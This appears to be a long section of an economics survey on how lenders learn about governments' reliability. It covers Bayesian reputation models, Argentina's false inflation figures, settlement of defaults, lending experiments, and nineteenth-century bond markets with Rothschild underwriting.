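A deficit one percentage point of GDP larger than the IMF forecast raised the odds of a future default by about 2%. On average this added only 0.06 percentage points to the chance of default, because most countries are quite safe, but it added about 0.20 points for the riskiest 5%. Unexpected inflation had a similar effect, which was larger in emerging economies. Surprises in economic growth and in the current account (a country's balance of trade and income with the rest of the world) had no clear effect. This is what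 one would expect if lenders are judging governments, which have more control over deficits and inflation than over growth. However, the IMF's forecasts are only a stand-in for what lenders expected, and lenders might also see a bad deficit as a sign of economic trouble that the next forecast has missed.

In the model, lenders who have watched a country borrow learn almost nothing about its government's type from the default itself. They put the probability that the government is responsible at 2.28% just before a default and 2.31% just after. The country has already lost its reputation over the preceding decade, and fastest in the last three years, as it ran up its debts. Someone who knew only that the country had defaulted would learn a great deal, because the irresponsible type, which is less patient and finds default less painful, defaults about 48 times as often per year in office.

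This fits the rule that only surprises change a reputation. A likelihood ratio depends on what observers already know, and by the time of the default these lenders have seen nearly all the evidence. A default without a borrowing spree beforehand could still surprise them and damage the government's reputation much more. The exact figures come from a model with only two types and are not measurements of real lenders. But Fourakis also used the model to estimate reputation from actual borrowing records, and the estimates helped explain bond spreads beyond the usual economic and credit-history variables. Spreads differed by about 1.9 percentage points between the worst possible reputation and the best.

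### A false inflation figure

In early 2007 the Argentine government took control of the national statistics institute, dismissed its senior staff and began to publish inflation rates well below private estimates. Almost a quarter of its debt was in bonds whose payments rose with official inflation, so the government cheated bondholders by publishing false figures. Morelli and Moretti estimate that this saved it nearly $3.2 billion, around 1% of GDP.

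Researchers looked for a reputation effect in Argentina's dollar bonds, whose payments did not depend on the inflation figure. Understating inflation reduced what the government owed on its inflation-linked debt, which should if anything have made the dollar bonds easier to pay. If spreads on the dollar bonds rose when the government understated inflation, lenders had probably learned something about the government.

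Only an unexpected understatement should have this effect, but nobody could observe lenders' expectations directly. Morelli and Moretti inferred them from break-even inflation, the inflation rate at which an investor would earn the same on an ordinary peso bond as on an inflation-linked one. If break-even inflation fell when the government announced the monthly figure, the figure was lower than investors had expected.

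They compared 24 days around announcements with 234 other days between January 2007 and February 2008. News about inflation arrived mainly on the announcement days, while other influences on the markets should have been about equally strong on both kinds of day. The extra movement on announcement days therefore isolates the effect:

effect = (covariance on announcement days − covariance on other days) ÷ (variance on announcement days − variance on other days).

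The covariance is between changes in break-even inflation and percentage changes in the spread, and the variance is that of break-even inflation. The published values give (−0.573 + 0.017)/(0.294² − 0.189²), or about −11. The main estimate, which also controls for world markets, is about −10. An inflation figure one percentage point lower than expected raised the spread by roughly 10%, for example from 3 percentage points to 3.3.

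A lower figure could also mean that inflation really had fallen, but a real fall should have reassured holders of dollar bonds. The false figures may instead have made default more likely by damaging the economy. Morelli and Moretti checked the share prices of Argentine companies and found no clear reaction, although with so few announcements they could have missed a modest one.

The effect disappeared after the first year, even though the government kept publishing false figures until 2012. Morelli and Moretti conclude that lenders had by then made up their minds about the government. Their later estimates rest on stronger assumptions, because they could no longer show that the announcements surprised anyone. But the learning account also predicts this lack of surprise, since lenders who already know that a government lies learn nothing new from another false figure.

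### Settling an old default

A new government inherits its predecessor's debts and bad reputation. In Cole and colleagues' model, it can show that it is different by paying part of the old debt. The payment is convincing if a government of the old type would not have found it worthwhile.

Suppose that a loan a government never repays is worth 10 to it, and that borrowing and repaying honestly is worth 5 a year. Every government values next year at 95% of this one. An unstable government has a 30% chance of still being in office next year, and a stable one has a 90% chance. The unstable government would settle only in order to borrow once more and default again, so the most it would pay is

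0.30 × 0.95 × 10 = 2.85.

The stable government has a 90% chance of surviving each year, so each further year of honest borrowing counts for 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 of the one before. Regaining access to credit is worth

5 × (0.855 + 0.855² + 0.855³ + …) ≈ 29.5.

Any settlement between 2.85 and 29.5 can therefore come only from a stable government. Cole and colleagues argue that the settlement should fall at the bottom of this range, since a payment of 3 rules out an unstable government just as effectively as a payment of 20. The settlement also need not grow as unpaid interest accumulates. This would explain why creditors have reopened their markets to governments that paid only a fraction of what they owed.

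The London *Times* wrote in 1847 that the people of Indiana would one day be "rich enough to buy a character". Some governments did later borrow again soon after settling their defaults. Minnesota defaulted on its railroad bonds in 1860, settled in 1881 at fifty cents on the dollar and sold new bonds within a year. Honduras defaulted in 1872 and 1873. In 1926 it agreed to pay £1.2 million over 30 years to clear a debt of more than £30 million, and it got a new loan two years later.

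In other cases, settling a default did not restore a government's access to loans. Costa Rica settled in 1885 and serviced its new bonds for ten years without issuing any more. It obtained new loans only in 1911, after two further defaults, under an agreement that let the bankers' representative collect its customs duties if it defaulted again. Cole and colleagues attribute the new loans to this safeguard, not to the settlement. The Latin American governments that defaulted in the 1930s settled in the 1940s and 1950s, apparently without regaining access to private lenders.

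Even the cases that fit are weak evidence. Governments would also settle before borrowing again if creditors simply refused to lend until they were paid. The histories mostly record dates and sums, and give little evidence that the government that settled was more stable than the one that had defaulted. Cole and colleagues also point out that an unstable government with plentiful exports may find it easier to pay than a stable one without them, so lenders who ignored export income would mistake wealth for stability.

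### News about the economy

A default can reveal the state of a government's economy even if all governments have the same character. *Persistent Gaps and Default Traps* (Catão, Fostel and Kapur, 2009) models a government that sees a shock to this year's output that lenders cannot see. A fraction ρ of the shock carries over into next year. The government defaults only if the shock is worse than a certain threshold. Lenders who see a default conclude that the economy is in bad shape and will stay that way for a while, so they charge more for the next loan.

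For example, suppose the shocks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4% of output, and the government defaults when the shock is worse than −4%, which happens about one time in six. Lenders then estimate the shock at −6.1% on average after a default and +1.2% after a payment. If half of the shock carries over to the next year, they expect that year's output to be 3.1% below normal after a default and 0.6% above normal after a payment. If none of it carried over, lenders would learn nothing about next year from a default, and the default would not affect the price of the next loan.

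Catão and colleagues tested this on bond spreads going back to the 1870s. Before 1914, the average spread was about 2 percentage points. A country that had been in default for 8% of the years on record, the sample average, paid over 0.4 points more than one that had never defaulted. The premium was larger in countries where shocks to output lasted longer. This supports their reading, because if only a government's character mattered, there would be no reason to expect the persistence of shocks to affect the premium. The premium was smaller where output was more volatile. Catão and colleagues suggest that lenders learn less from a default in a volatile economy, or excuse it more easily, as Grossman and Van Huyck would expect. The evidence from 1994 to 2004 is less clear. Past defaulters still paid more, but the data could not separate the effects of persistence and volatility from that of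 default history.

Their theory may also explain part of what Cruces and Trebesch found. If countries with worse shocks impose larger haircuts, as Edwards reports, lenders would see a large haircut as a sign that the economy may stay weak, and spreads would rise even if nobody thought worse of the government. The Argentine case is much harder to explain this way, because a weak economy doesn't force a government to understate inflation, and Argentina's economy was growing faster than the regional average.

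News about output should also go out of date sooner than news about character. Lenders can check their fears against published GDP figures within a year or two, and a strong recovery should bring the spread back down even if the same government is in office. If the default had revealed that the government was unreliable, a recovery would lower the spread less, and lenders would be waiting for a new government or to see how the current one behaved in the next slump.

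## How an unreliable government can imitate a reliable one

Lenders can apply Bayes' rule to a payment only if they know how often each type of government pays. This is hard to know when an unreliable government pays to pass for a reliable one, because how often it does so depends on what it expects lenders to conclude. Two papers from 1982 solved this problem for monopolists trying to scare off competitors. Applied to lending, their reasoning implies that a government may pay its debts without fail for years while lenders learn nothing about its type.

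### Why a little doubt makes lending possible

Suppose a government is either a commitment type, which always repays, or an opportunist, which repays only when doing so leaves it better off. Suppose also that lenders are certain they face an opportunist, and everyone knows it will ask for exactly ten loans. It would default on the tenth because it has no later loan to protect, so nobody makes the tenth loan. The government then has nothing to lose by defaulting on the ninth, so nobody makes that one either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier loan, so nobody lends at all.

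The economist Reinhard Selten found this puzzle in a chain store that faces one local competitor after another. Reasoning back from the last town implies that the chain will never start a costly price war, although one would expect it to fight the first few competitors to frighten off the rest. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out the odd implication that even after watching the chain fight every earlier competitor, the next one would still confidently expect it not to fight.

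The puzzle disappears once competitors are slightly unsure about the chain. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, assume a small chance that the chain enjoys fighting. Milgrom and Roberts assume that competitors think the chain may be following a simple rule, such as always fighting. In lending, the equivalent is a small chance that the government is the commitment type.

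Lending can continue even if every lender knows that the government is an opportunist, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with the same observation about a chain store and its competitors. A lender who knows the truth can still expect to be repaid if the government is trying to fool other lenders.

### The last two loans

Suppose two loans remain. The lender believes with probability m = 0.3 that the government is the commitment type, and breaks even when the chance of repayment is b = 0.5. An opportunist always defaults on the last loan, so the lender makes that loan only if its belief has reached 0.5 by then.

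What should an opportunist do about the loan before it? If all opportunists repaid, a repayment would reveal nothing. The belief would stay at 0.3, the last lender would refuse, and the opportunists would have repaid for nothing. If no opportunist repaid, a repayment would prove that the government was the commitment type. The last lender would then gladly lend, and an opportunist could gain by repaying once and defaulting afterwards. The only stable outcome is in between, with just enough opportunists repaying to bring the belief after a repayment to exactly b. If s is the chance that an opportunist repays, Bayes' rule requires

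m / (m + (1 − m)s) = b, which gives s = m(1 − b) / ((1 − m)b) = 0.15/0.35 ≈ 0.43.

Out of 100 such governments, 30 are commitment types and all 30 repay. Of the 70 opportunists, 30 repay and 40 default. The lender is therefore repaid 60% of the time, more than the 50% it needs, even though it thinks only 30% of these governments are trustworthy. Half of the 60 that repay are commitment types, so after a repayment, the lender's belief that the government is a commitment type rises from 0.3 to 0.5.

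At that belief, the last lender is indifferent between lending and refusing, and it lends just often enough to make the opportunist indifferent between repaying and defaulting. For example, if repaying costs the government 90 and the next loan is worth 140 to it, the lender lends with probability 90/140, or 64%.

Finance ministers don't decide at random whether to default. Milgrom and Roberts offer a more natural interpretation, in which each player acts on exact knowledge of its own gains and losses, which others don't have. The 43% is then the share of opportunists whose circumstances make repayment worthwhile.

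### Long records that reveal nothing

With more loans to come, an opportunist has more to lose by defaulting. The table shows what happens with five loans, starting from the same belief of 0.3.

| Loans left, including this one | Lender's belief before | Chance that an opportunist repays | Overall chance of repayment | Belief after a repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | 100% | 100% | 0.30 |
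| 4 | 0.30 | 100% | 100% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 100% | 100% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 43% | 60% | 0.50 |
| 1, if the lender makes it | 0.50 | 0% | 50% | 1.00 |

Every government repays the first three loans, so lenders learn nothing from those repayments. Economists call this pooling. On the last loan the two types behave differently, which is called separating. Repaying that loan proves that the government is the commitment type, but it has no later loan on which to use this reputation.

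In general, with N loans to go, lenders will lend if m is at least b^N. An opportunist has to leave the next lender with a belief of at least b^(N − 1). If m is below that level, the overall chance of repayment is m / b^(N − 1), which is at least b only when m is at least b^N. With b = 0.5 and ten loans to go, the threshold is about 0.001.

Suppose lenders think there is one chance in a thousand that a government is the commitment type, and that it will ask for 20 loans. Either type will certainly repay the first ten, so lenders are right to make these loans even though they are 99.9% sure that the government is an opportunist. Because both types repay, lenders are still 99.9% sure after ten repayments. Repayment here is no more informative than a promise, although it costs real money and so looks like an index in Jervis's sense. Lenders can therefore see nearly all governments repay and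 still learn almost nothing about which ones are the commitment type.

However, a small doubt matters much less for ordinary lending than the famous example suggests, because the tiny prior in that example depends heavily on setting b at 0.5. A lender who needs only a 50% chance of repayment must be charging an enormous interest rate. If the safe rate is 5%, a government pays 16.7%, and lenders lose everything in a default, they need a 90% chance of repayment. With b = 0.9, ten loans require a prior of 0.35, and a prior of 0.001 is enough only if at least 66 loans remain.

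The calculation also assumes that the government values the next loan at least as much as the repayment it makes now. If it values the next loan less, several later loans together may still be worth the repayment. Kreps and Wilson find that in the equivalent case their monopolist still imitates when enough rounds remain, although the last few rounds become more complicated. If the monopolist cares too little about the future, it gives in at the first challenge. Similarly, a very impatient opportunist would default on its first loan, and lenders would learn its type at once.

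This assumption is demanding for a government that keeps replacing one loan with another of the same size. Each time, it repays the loan plus interest and receives only the amount of the loan, so if it cares only about cash, it should default now. It has a reason to repay if its loans are growing, or if the new money will arrive when it needs money much more than it does now.

The temptation to default also varies with circumstances. *Collateral and Reputation in a Model of Strategic Defaults* (Lukyanov, 2023) applies Kreps and Wilson's approach to a person who borrows against an asset such as a house. The opportunist in this model always repays if the asset's price turns out high, always defaults if it is very low, and sometimes repays in between. Default is most tempting when the price has fallen, so repaying then is good evidence of honesty. An opportunist gives up least by imitating an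 honest borrower in good times, which gives lenders another reason to put more weight on a payment made in a slump.

### Borrowers and lenders in the laboratory

Real people have played the lending version of this game. Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, had one borrower meet lenders over eight rounds, many times over, and paid a small known share of borrowers in a way that made them prefer to repay. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, gives the payoffs, in an experimental currency, for a version in which that share was a third:

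| | Loan repaid | Default | No loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | 40 | −100 | 10 |
| Opportunistic borrower | 60 | 150 | 10 |

A lender here needs a 79% chance of repayment. By the formulas above, opportunists should repay in the first three rounds, and about 80% of them should repay in the fourth. After that, they should default more and more often.

Camerer and Weigelt found roughly this pattern, except that opportunists repaid more often and for longer than predicted. They attributed this to a "homemade" belief among lenders that another 17% or so of borrowers would prefer to repay, whatever the experimenters paid them. In the version where a third of borrowers were reliable, such a belief would delay the first default by a round or two.

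Neral and Ochs (1992) repeated the experiment in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building* and, with the same payoffs, got much the same results. When they changed the borrowers' payoffs, play changed systematically, but not in the direction the theory predicted, and the homemade beliefs explanation could not account for this.

This part of the theory is counterintuitive. The formula for s contains only the lender's belief and break-even point, so a stronger temptation to default should change how often lenders lend near the end, but not the opportunist's chance of repaying then. People may well not reason this way. Schmidt also fitted several modified versions of the theory to the experimental data. Some fitted well, but the size of the modification they needed differed between experiments. The experiments therefore support the broad claim that opportunists imitate reliable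 borrowers early and stop near the end, but give much less support to the exact probabilities.

### When a record takes time to work

In Kreps and Wilson's model, imitation is strongest at the start, when the most loans are still to come. Diamond's *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets* reaches the opposite result for markets with many bad borrowers, because the interest rate depends on the borrower's record and lenders cannot see what the borrower does with the money.

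In an example with invented numbers, lenders can earn 5% elsewhere. A safe project turns $1 into $1.15. A risky project turns $1 into $1.25 four times out of five and into nothing otherwise, so it returns $1 on average. Some borrowers have only safe projects, some have only risky ones, and a few can choose between the two. Lenders see only whether a borrower repays, and they never lend again to one who defaults. Borrowers expect many more loans if they do not default, and they value a dollar next year at 80 cents today.

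If 40% of borrowers have only risky projects, lenders have to charge 14.1% on a first loan. At that rate, a borrower who can choose between a safe and a risky project would keep less than 1 cent from the safe one but 8.7 cents on average from the risky one, because the lender bears most of the loss if it fails. The risky project therefore earns the borrower 7.8 cents more. It also carries a 20% chance of losing access to later loans, which are worth about 25 cents at this stage, but that expected loss of 5 cents is smaller than the gain, so the borrower chooses the risky project.

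Each round of defaults removes some of the bad borrowers, and the interest rate falls for those that remain. By the seventh loan it is 8.2%. Gambling now adds 6.6 cents, but access to later loans is worth 34 cents, so a 20% chance of losing that access costs 6.8 cents on average. The borrower switches to the safe project and, with many loans still ahead, stays with it. If only 10% of borrowers had been bad, the interest rate on the first loan would have been 7.1%, and the borrower would have chosen the safe project from the beginning.

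About a quarter of borrowers that gamble on all of the first six loans will still have a perfect record. Their record is partly luck, but it gives them a good reason to behave well from then on. Diamond writes about borrowers with investment projects, but a government can gamble in a similar way, for example by borrowing heavily in the hope that the price of its main export will stay high.

### Accidents and false reputations

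Kreps and Wilson admit that they chose a model in which a reputation is easily destroyed. A single default proves that the government is an opportunist, so opportunists are very careful. In reality, payments sometimes fail by accident. Schmidt adds a small chance that an intended payment doesn't arrive, which allows a borrower to default and still keep some of its reputation.

Suppose accidents cause 5% of intended payments to fail and 5% of intended defaults to end in payment. A lender is 90% sure that a government is the commitment type, and the government then misses a payment. If opportunists never mean to pay, the lender's belief falls to 32%. If opportunists always mean to pay, it stays at 90%, because either type would miss a payment only by accident.

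If lenders thought that every government was trying to pay, they would forgive any missed payment, and an opportunist would then have a reason to default and claim that the payment was lost in the post. An opportunist therefore cannot imitate the commitment type perfectly. It has to cheat often enough that lenders have some reason to hold a missed payment against it, and over time its cheating shows up in its record.

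Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson generalised this argument in *Imperfect monitoring and impermanent reputations*. When others see only noisy evidence of what a player does, a false reputation for commitment cannot last for ever. Suppose a commitment type misses 2% of its payments by accident, while an opportunist misses 6% because it also cheats occasionally. A lender who was 80% sure that a government was the commitment type would be 22% sure after 100 payments with six missed, and 2% sure after 200 payments with twelve missed.

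Lenders may not have that much time, since 200 payments at two a year take a century. The argument also depends on the government's type staying the same, and over a century it will almost certainly change. If the type can change, lenders have reason to discount old evidence, and an opportunist that takes over from a reliable government can benefit from its predecessor's reputation for a while.

### Graduating after a default

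In *Reputation and Sovereign Default*, Amador and Phelan model a government that switches at random between a commitment type and an opportunist, and outsiders don't see the switch. The commitment type borrows as lenders expect it to. The opportunist borrows exactly the same amount, because any other amount would reveal its type, so lenders can identify it only when it defaults. The default wipes out the debt and reduces the government's reputation to zero. The country can borrow again at once, but only at a high interest rate.

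The opportunist defaults at an unpredictable moment, and the longer it goes without defaulting, the more likely it becomes to do so. Lenders still see the country as safer, because a government that has gone so long without a default is less likely to be an opportunist. If lenders initially put the chance that the government is an opportunist at 80%, and an opportunist would default in the coming year with a probability of 20%, they expect a default with a probability of 0.80 × 0.20, or 16%. Later, the chance that the government is an opportunist may have fallen to 10%, while the probability that an opportunist would default within the year has risen to 80%, so lenders expect a default with a probability of only 8%.

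By the graduation date, a finite time after the last default, any opportunist would have defaulted. From then on lenders are sure that the government is the commitment type, so another year of payment adds nothing to its reputation. The interest rate stops falling but does not reach the safe rate, since an opportunist could still come to power and default immediately.

This pattern fits several facts about sovereign debt. Countries that have recently defaulted are more likely to default again, and they get into trouble at levels of debt that others carry easily. Some become trusted borrowers, but only after decades. Economic conditions also predict the timing of defaults poorly, as one would expect if opportunists default at random times.

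Imitation in this model depends on a growing debt. While the opportunist keeps repaying, it receives more from new loans than it pays on old ones, by a constant margin. This satisfies the demanding assumption that the next loan must be worth at least the current repayment. Once the opportunist can no longer get the full margin, it defaults with certainty, even if new loans would still exceed repayments. Lenders still break even on average, because later governments of the commitment type repay the debt that opportunists leave them.

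As the opportunist's reputation improves, it can borrow more, and at better prices, but its debt always grows correspondingly. In equilibrium, it is never better off than it was just after a default, when it had no reputation and no debt. If it were, it would not be willing to default at a random moment.

If bad news makes the country suddenly poorer, its debt becomes too large for its reputation, and an opportunist may default at once. If the government keeps paying, its reputation jumps, because lenders have just seen it pass up a default that an opportunist might well have chosen. After good news, no government defaults for a while, so lenders learn nothing from continued payment.

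### When both types pay the same price

Amador and Phelan's opportunist copies everything the reliable government does except repay. In the preliminary draft *Sound and Fury*, Stangebye and Wright (2021) find that copying how much a reliable government borrows may not be worthwhile. One type of government in their model values the next year at about 90% of the present year, and the other, less patient type values it at about 75%. Both types also suffer temporary cash shortages that lenders can't see. Stangebye and Wright fit the model to Russia after 2010.

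Lenders cannot see which type they face, so both types borrow at the same interest rate. The patient government pays a higher rate than it would if lenders knew its type, and the added interest leads it to default more often. The impatient government pays a lower rate than it otherwise would and defaults less often. Their default rates are therefore more similar than they would be if lenders could tell the types apart, even though neither government is trying to imitate the other.

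Lenders' beliefs about the government's type swing widely. On average, a default raises the probability they assign to the impatient type by 38 percentage points, and a debt auction moves it up or down by 13 points. But interest rates hardly respond, because the two types are about equally likely to default. Stangebye and Wright call this the "Macbeth effect", after the line about sound and fury that also gave their draft its title.

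If a better reputation barely lowers the interest rate, the impatient government has little reason to borrow less to earn one. The patient government sometimes cuts its borrowing so much that the impatient one would not imitate it, and it reveals its type completely in 12.8% of the periods in which it repays. Lenders can then learn a good deal about a government's type from its budget but make little use of what they learn.

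Fourakis's larger estimate of how much reputation affects spreads deserves more weight, because Fourakis checked it against actual bond spreads. Lenders can still learn from Stangebye and Wright's reasoning that similar default rates in two groups of governments do not show that the groups have similar dispositions, since a shared interest rate may be making them behave alike.

### Is anyone never tempted?

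An opportunist can imitate a commitment type only if lenders believe that commitment types might exist. Pei (2020), in *Trust and Betrayals*, objects to building a theory on a commitment type, a player that mechanically keeps its word, because every other player's behaviour then depends on what the modeller has assumed the commitment type does. Unlike a real person or government, a commitment type also does not react when its circumstances change.

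Kreps and Wilson had a similar worry. They suspected that a theorist could get almost any result by choosing the right small uncertainty. They thought the analysis would then depend on how one picks that uncertainty, and that "nothing in the theory of games will help one to do this".

In Pei's model, every type would gain by cheating, and the types differ only in how much. Pei writes about sellers and buyers, but the model can be restated for loans. A government gets 1 from a loan if it defaults and 1 − θ if it repays, where θ is its cost of repaying. Lenders can't see θ, but they know it is above zero for every government. Each lender will lend only if the chance of repayment is high enough, say at least 80%.

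Reputation can still be valuable, because governments with a high cost of repaying can benefit from the chance that their cost is low. Suppose that a government's cost is 0.6. If lenders knew this, the most it could get would be an average of 0.4 per period, even if it was very patient. If they think its cost might instead be 0.2, it can get up to

(1 − 0.8 × 0.6) × (1 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.50.

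The low-cost government gains nothing from the confusion. This maximum is also the same for any probability above zero that lenders initially assign to that government.

To reach this maximum, a government alternates between building its reputation and exploiting it. In the equilibria that Pei constructs, lenders at first learn slowly from how many times it has kept and broken its word. Even the type with the lowest cost defaults occasionally, so one default does not expose a government, and it can rebuild its reputation by repaying. Eventually lenders stop learning, and from then on no type gains from their uncertainty.

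Pei's assumption fits governments better than the assumption that one type can never default. Even the stalwart in the earlier examples sometimes failed to pay in a slump, and it is hard to name a government that would pay its bondholders however much its people suffered. This objection weakens Kreps and Wilson's argument less than one might expect, because lenders only need to suspect that such a government might exist. But that suspicion has to be strong when few loans remain or when lenders will lend only if they expect to be repaid nine times out of ten.

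Neither approach shows that lenders must trust a government in the first place. Pei describes the best outcome for the player with the reputation, but the same model allows outcomes in which nobody ever trusts anyone. In that best outcome, every type except those with the highest and lowest costs keeps its word at the same long-run rate, 80% in this example. A lender who counted defaults over a very long period could not tell these governments apart, however much their repayment costs differed.

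## Tomz's evidence from three centuries of lending

Amsterdam was the centre of foreign lending in the eighteenth century, and London took its place after the Napoleonic Wars. Tomz collected records of both markets, and of later ones, from archives in nine countries. He used these records to check whether lenders charge first-time borrowers more, whether they cite a government's past conduct when explaining their decisions, and whether they treat a default in a slump differently from one in good times.

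### What new and seasoned borrowers paid

In both markets, Tomz compared first-time government borrowers with seasoned borrowers, which had been repaying their debts for years. First-time borrowers paid higher interest rates, and the difference shrank as they built a record of repayment.

In his figures for 30 governments in 1872, new borrowers and past defaulters paid more than 8%, while governments with good records paid about 5.5%. Significant differences remained after he controlled for each government's debt and its country's export earnings. If lenders expected to lose half their money in a default, an extra 2.5 percentage points would cover roughly an extra 5% chance of default each year. Their caution was reasonable, because the 1870s brought one of the worst waves of default on record, with at least 30% of the world's debtor governments in default at once.

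The new borrowers are the most useful part of the comparison because they had not yet broken any promises. But 30 governments are too few to rule out many other explanations. New borrowers were often young states with weak tax offices and disputed borders, and a lender could charge more for those risks without judging the government's character.

*External debt and commitment mechanisms*, a study of Danish loans in Holland between 1763 and 1825, finds that Denmark earned good terms by servicing its loans well. Investors had confidence in it, and its bond yields reflected that. The study concludes that Denmark kept paying because a default would have damaged its economy and cut off its access to foreign loans. It calls this loss of access "reputation", so the Danish case fits the punishment account about as well as it fits Tomz's.

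Most governments in default could not borrow at any price. Tomz found that, of 16 governments that defaulted between 1820 and 1870, only Greece raised a new loan before settling. Greece could borrow in 1833 because Britain, France and Russia guaranteed the loan, so lenders were trusting the guarantors.

Robert Jervis wrote in an endorsement of Tomz's book that it clearly establishes the effect of a state's past behaviour on the interest it pays. The figures for 1872 support this, but they are weaker evidence of why lenders charged more. Gersovitz's summary is that governments sought a reputation for compliance so that they could borrow again. Eaton and Gersovitz's theory, in which lenders learn nothing about the borrower, also predicts this.

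### Other reasons for a falling premium

The average premium on new borrowers can fall even if lenders never learn anything. Suppose lenders know from the start that six of ten new borrowers are safe and four are risky. They charge the safe ones 5% and the risky ones 9%, so the average is 6.6%. Within a few years the risky ones default and drop out of the group with good records. The average for the rest is 5%, although no government's rate has changed.

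To rule this out, one can check whether lenders charged good and bad newcomers the same at first. *Bonds and Brands* (Flandreau and Flores 2009) provides some evidence by listing the yields at issue of London loans from the 1820s. Brazil borrowed at 6.7% in 1824 and paid throughout the decade. Peru borrowed at 6.8% in 1822, Guatemala at 6.8% in 1825 and Mexico at 6.7% in 1825, and all three were in arrears by early 1828. Lenders apparently could not tell Brazil from the others in advance, as Tomz's theory assumes.

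Lenders can also learn about a government from sources other than its payment record. In other work with two co-authors, Flandreau studies the revenues that nineteenth-century governments pledged as security for their loans, and argues that these pledges gave investors information about little-known borrowers. An investor who could read about a country's customs revenue in the loan contract might accept a lower interest rate, whether or not the country had a long record.

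A country may become richer and better governed while it builds up its record. Comparing many governments in the same year, as Tomz did for 1872, removes the effect of world interest rates, but not the effect of these changes.

### The bank's name as a guide

In the early 1820s Gregor MacGregor sold London investors the bonds of Poyais, a country that did not exist. Flandreau and Flores think that investors who knew so little about borrowers could hardly have judged them by their conduct, and that they judged the bank that sold the bonds instead. They criticise Tomz for treating investors as small, identical and rather helpless, when some of the banks they dealt with knew a great deal.

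A bank earned fees on every loan it sold, so it had a reason to praise bad borrowers as well as good ones. But the House of Rothschild had more to lose from doing so than its rivals. It led the market in government loans and had about £4.4 million of capital in the 1820s, compared with half a million for Barings, its nearest competitor. If it sponsored a loan that failed, investors would trust its next one less, so it chose its borrowers carefully and sometimes supported their bonds afterwards. Governments also had a reason to keep paying, because they could not get comparable terms from a lesser bank.

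The loans of the 1820s fit this account well. Flandreau and Flores list 23 of them, to 15 countries. Rothschild sponsored five, to Austria, Brazil, Naples, Prussia and Russia, and none of these was in arrears at the end of 1829. Fifteen of the other 18 were in arrears. Only six of the 15 countries had avoided default, so someone picking five countries at random would have had about one chance in 500 of picking only ones that had avoided it.

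Investors seem to have considered which bank issued a loan. The Rothschild loans yielded between 5.4% and 6.2% at issue, while the median for the others was 7.1%. An 1825 guidebook for investors contained almost nothing about the finances of Chile or Portugal, but it named the bank. In February 1822 an Austrian ambassador attributed a rise in Neapolitan bonds to "the credit of a foreigner", meaning Rothschild. Austria had gone bankrupt in 1811, but with Rothschild's backing it borrowed at 6.1% in 1823, about the same rate as Prussia.

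Rothschild chose its borrowers, so the effect of the bank's name is hard to separate from the borrower's quality. Flandreau and Flores point to Brazil, whose 1824 loan, sold by lesser banks, attracted too few buyers, while the Rothschild loan a year later succeeded at a lower yield. Other governments on their list also borrowed more than once, and those cases weaken the comparison.

| Borrower | Yield on an earlier loan | Yield on a later loan |
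|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 6.7% (1824, Wilson and partners) | 5.9% (1825, Rothschild) |
| Mexico | 8.6% (1824, Goldschmidt) | 6.7% (1825, Barclay and partners) |
| Colombia | 7.1% (1822, Herring and partners) | 6.8% (1824, Goldschmidt) |
| Denmark | 6.5% (1821–22, Haldimand) | 4.0% (1825, Wilson) |
| Greece | 8.5% (1824, Loughnan) | 8.8% (1825, Ricardo) |
| Peru | 6.8% (1822, Kinder) | 7.7% (1825, Kinder) |

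Mexico's yield fell by more than twice as much as Brazil's over the same period, without Rothschild. The table is not good evidence for Tomz either, because two or three years is too little time to become a seasoned borrower, and Greece and Peru paid more the second time they borrowed.

Denmark fits Flandreau and Flores's argument poorly. It borrowed in 1825 at 4.0%, the lowest yield on the list, through a second-rank bank. Flandreau and Flores count the issue as a failure because the bonds lost 3.3% on the first day of trading, but even then the yield was only about 4.1%. They suggest that Denmark did not need Rothschild badly because it had constitutional oversight of its finances. But Denmark was an absolute monarchy until 1848, so its long record of payment in Holland seems a more likely explanation.

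Flandreau and Flores also looked at how bond spreads moved together between 1822 and 1829. Monthly changes in the spreads of Chile, Colombia, Peru and Spain exceeded 2 percentage points in 10.5% of cases, while those of Russia, Prussia and Naples, the Rothschild group, never did. When they used a 20% change in the spread as the threshold instead, 44% of the sharp movements in the group without Rothschild affected more than one country, compared with 11% in the Rothschild group. They conclude that investors treated bad news about one lesser bank's borrower as news about the others. But three of the four countries in the group without Rothschild were new South American republics, and investors might have lumped them together regardless of who had sold their bonds.

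More persuasive evidence comes from *Bad News Bankers* (Indarte 2022), which studied individual bonds from 1869 to 1914. When one government defaulted, other governments' bonds moved with the defaulting bond six times as strongly if the same bank had underwritten both, evidently because investors were revising their opinion of the bank.

### Learning about banks and states together

Lenders can judge a state by the reputation of its bank and by its own payment record, and the bank's reputation matters most while the record is short. Suppose investors think a new state is 40% likely to be reliable, and a careful bank accepts 90% of reliable applicants and 20% of unreliable ones. Once the bank accepts the state, investors' belief that it is reliable rises to 75%. Each year of payment raises that belief further. As in the first two-type example, a reliable government pays in 98% of years and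 an unreliable one in 80%. After ten years of payment, investors are 96% sure that the state is reliable if it has the bank's backing and 84% sure if it doesn't. After twenty years, the bank's backing makes little difference, with the figures at 99% and 97%.

This fits Diamond's point in *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets* that new borrowers most need a bank's monitoring. Indarte's result suggests that the bank's name mattered for longer than this arithmetic implies, perhaps because investors also counted on the bank to pressure governments in trouble.

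Flandreau and Flores' own evidence on Naples seems to show investors learning about a state. Banks usually sold new bonds below their market price, and the rise on the first day of trading measures this discount. The discount was 12.5% on Naples's first Rothschild loan in 1821 and only 0.7% on its loan of 1824. Flandreau and Flores explain that Rothschild had by then revealed what Naples was worth, so the bank could no longer charge as much for its approval. Investors had learned about Naples with Rothschild's help, and its cost of borrowing had fallen, as Tomz would predict.

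Bond prices did not always reflect this belief alone, though. When trouble in Spain disturbed the market in late 1822, the Rothschilds were the only buyers of a new Neapolitan issue. In June 1826, Neapolitan bonds made up 15% of the assets of their Paris branch. The price of these bonds therefore reflected the Rothschilds' support as well as investors' opinion of Naples.

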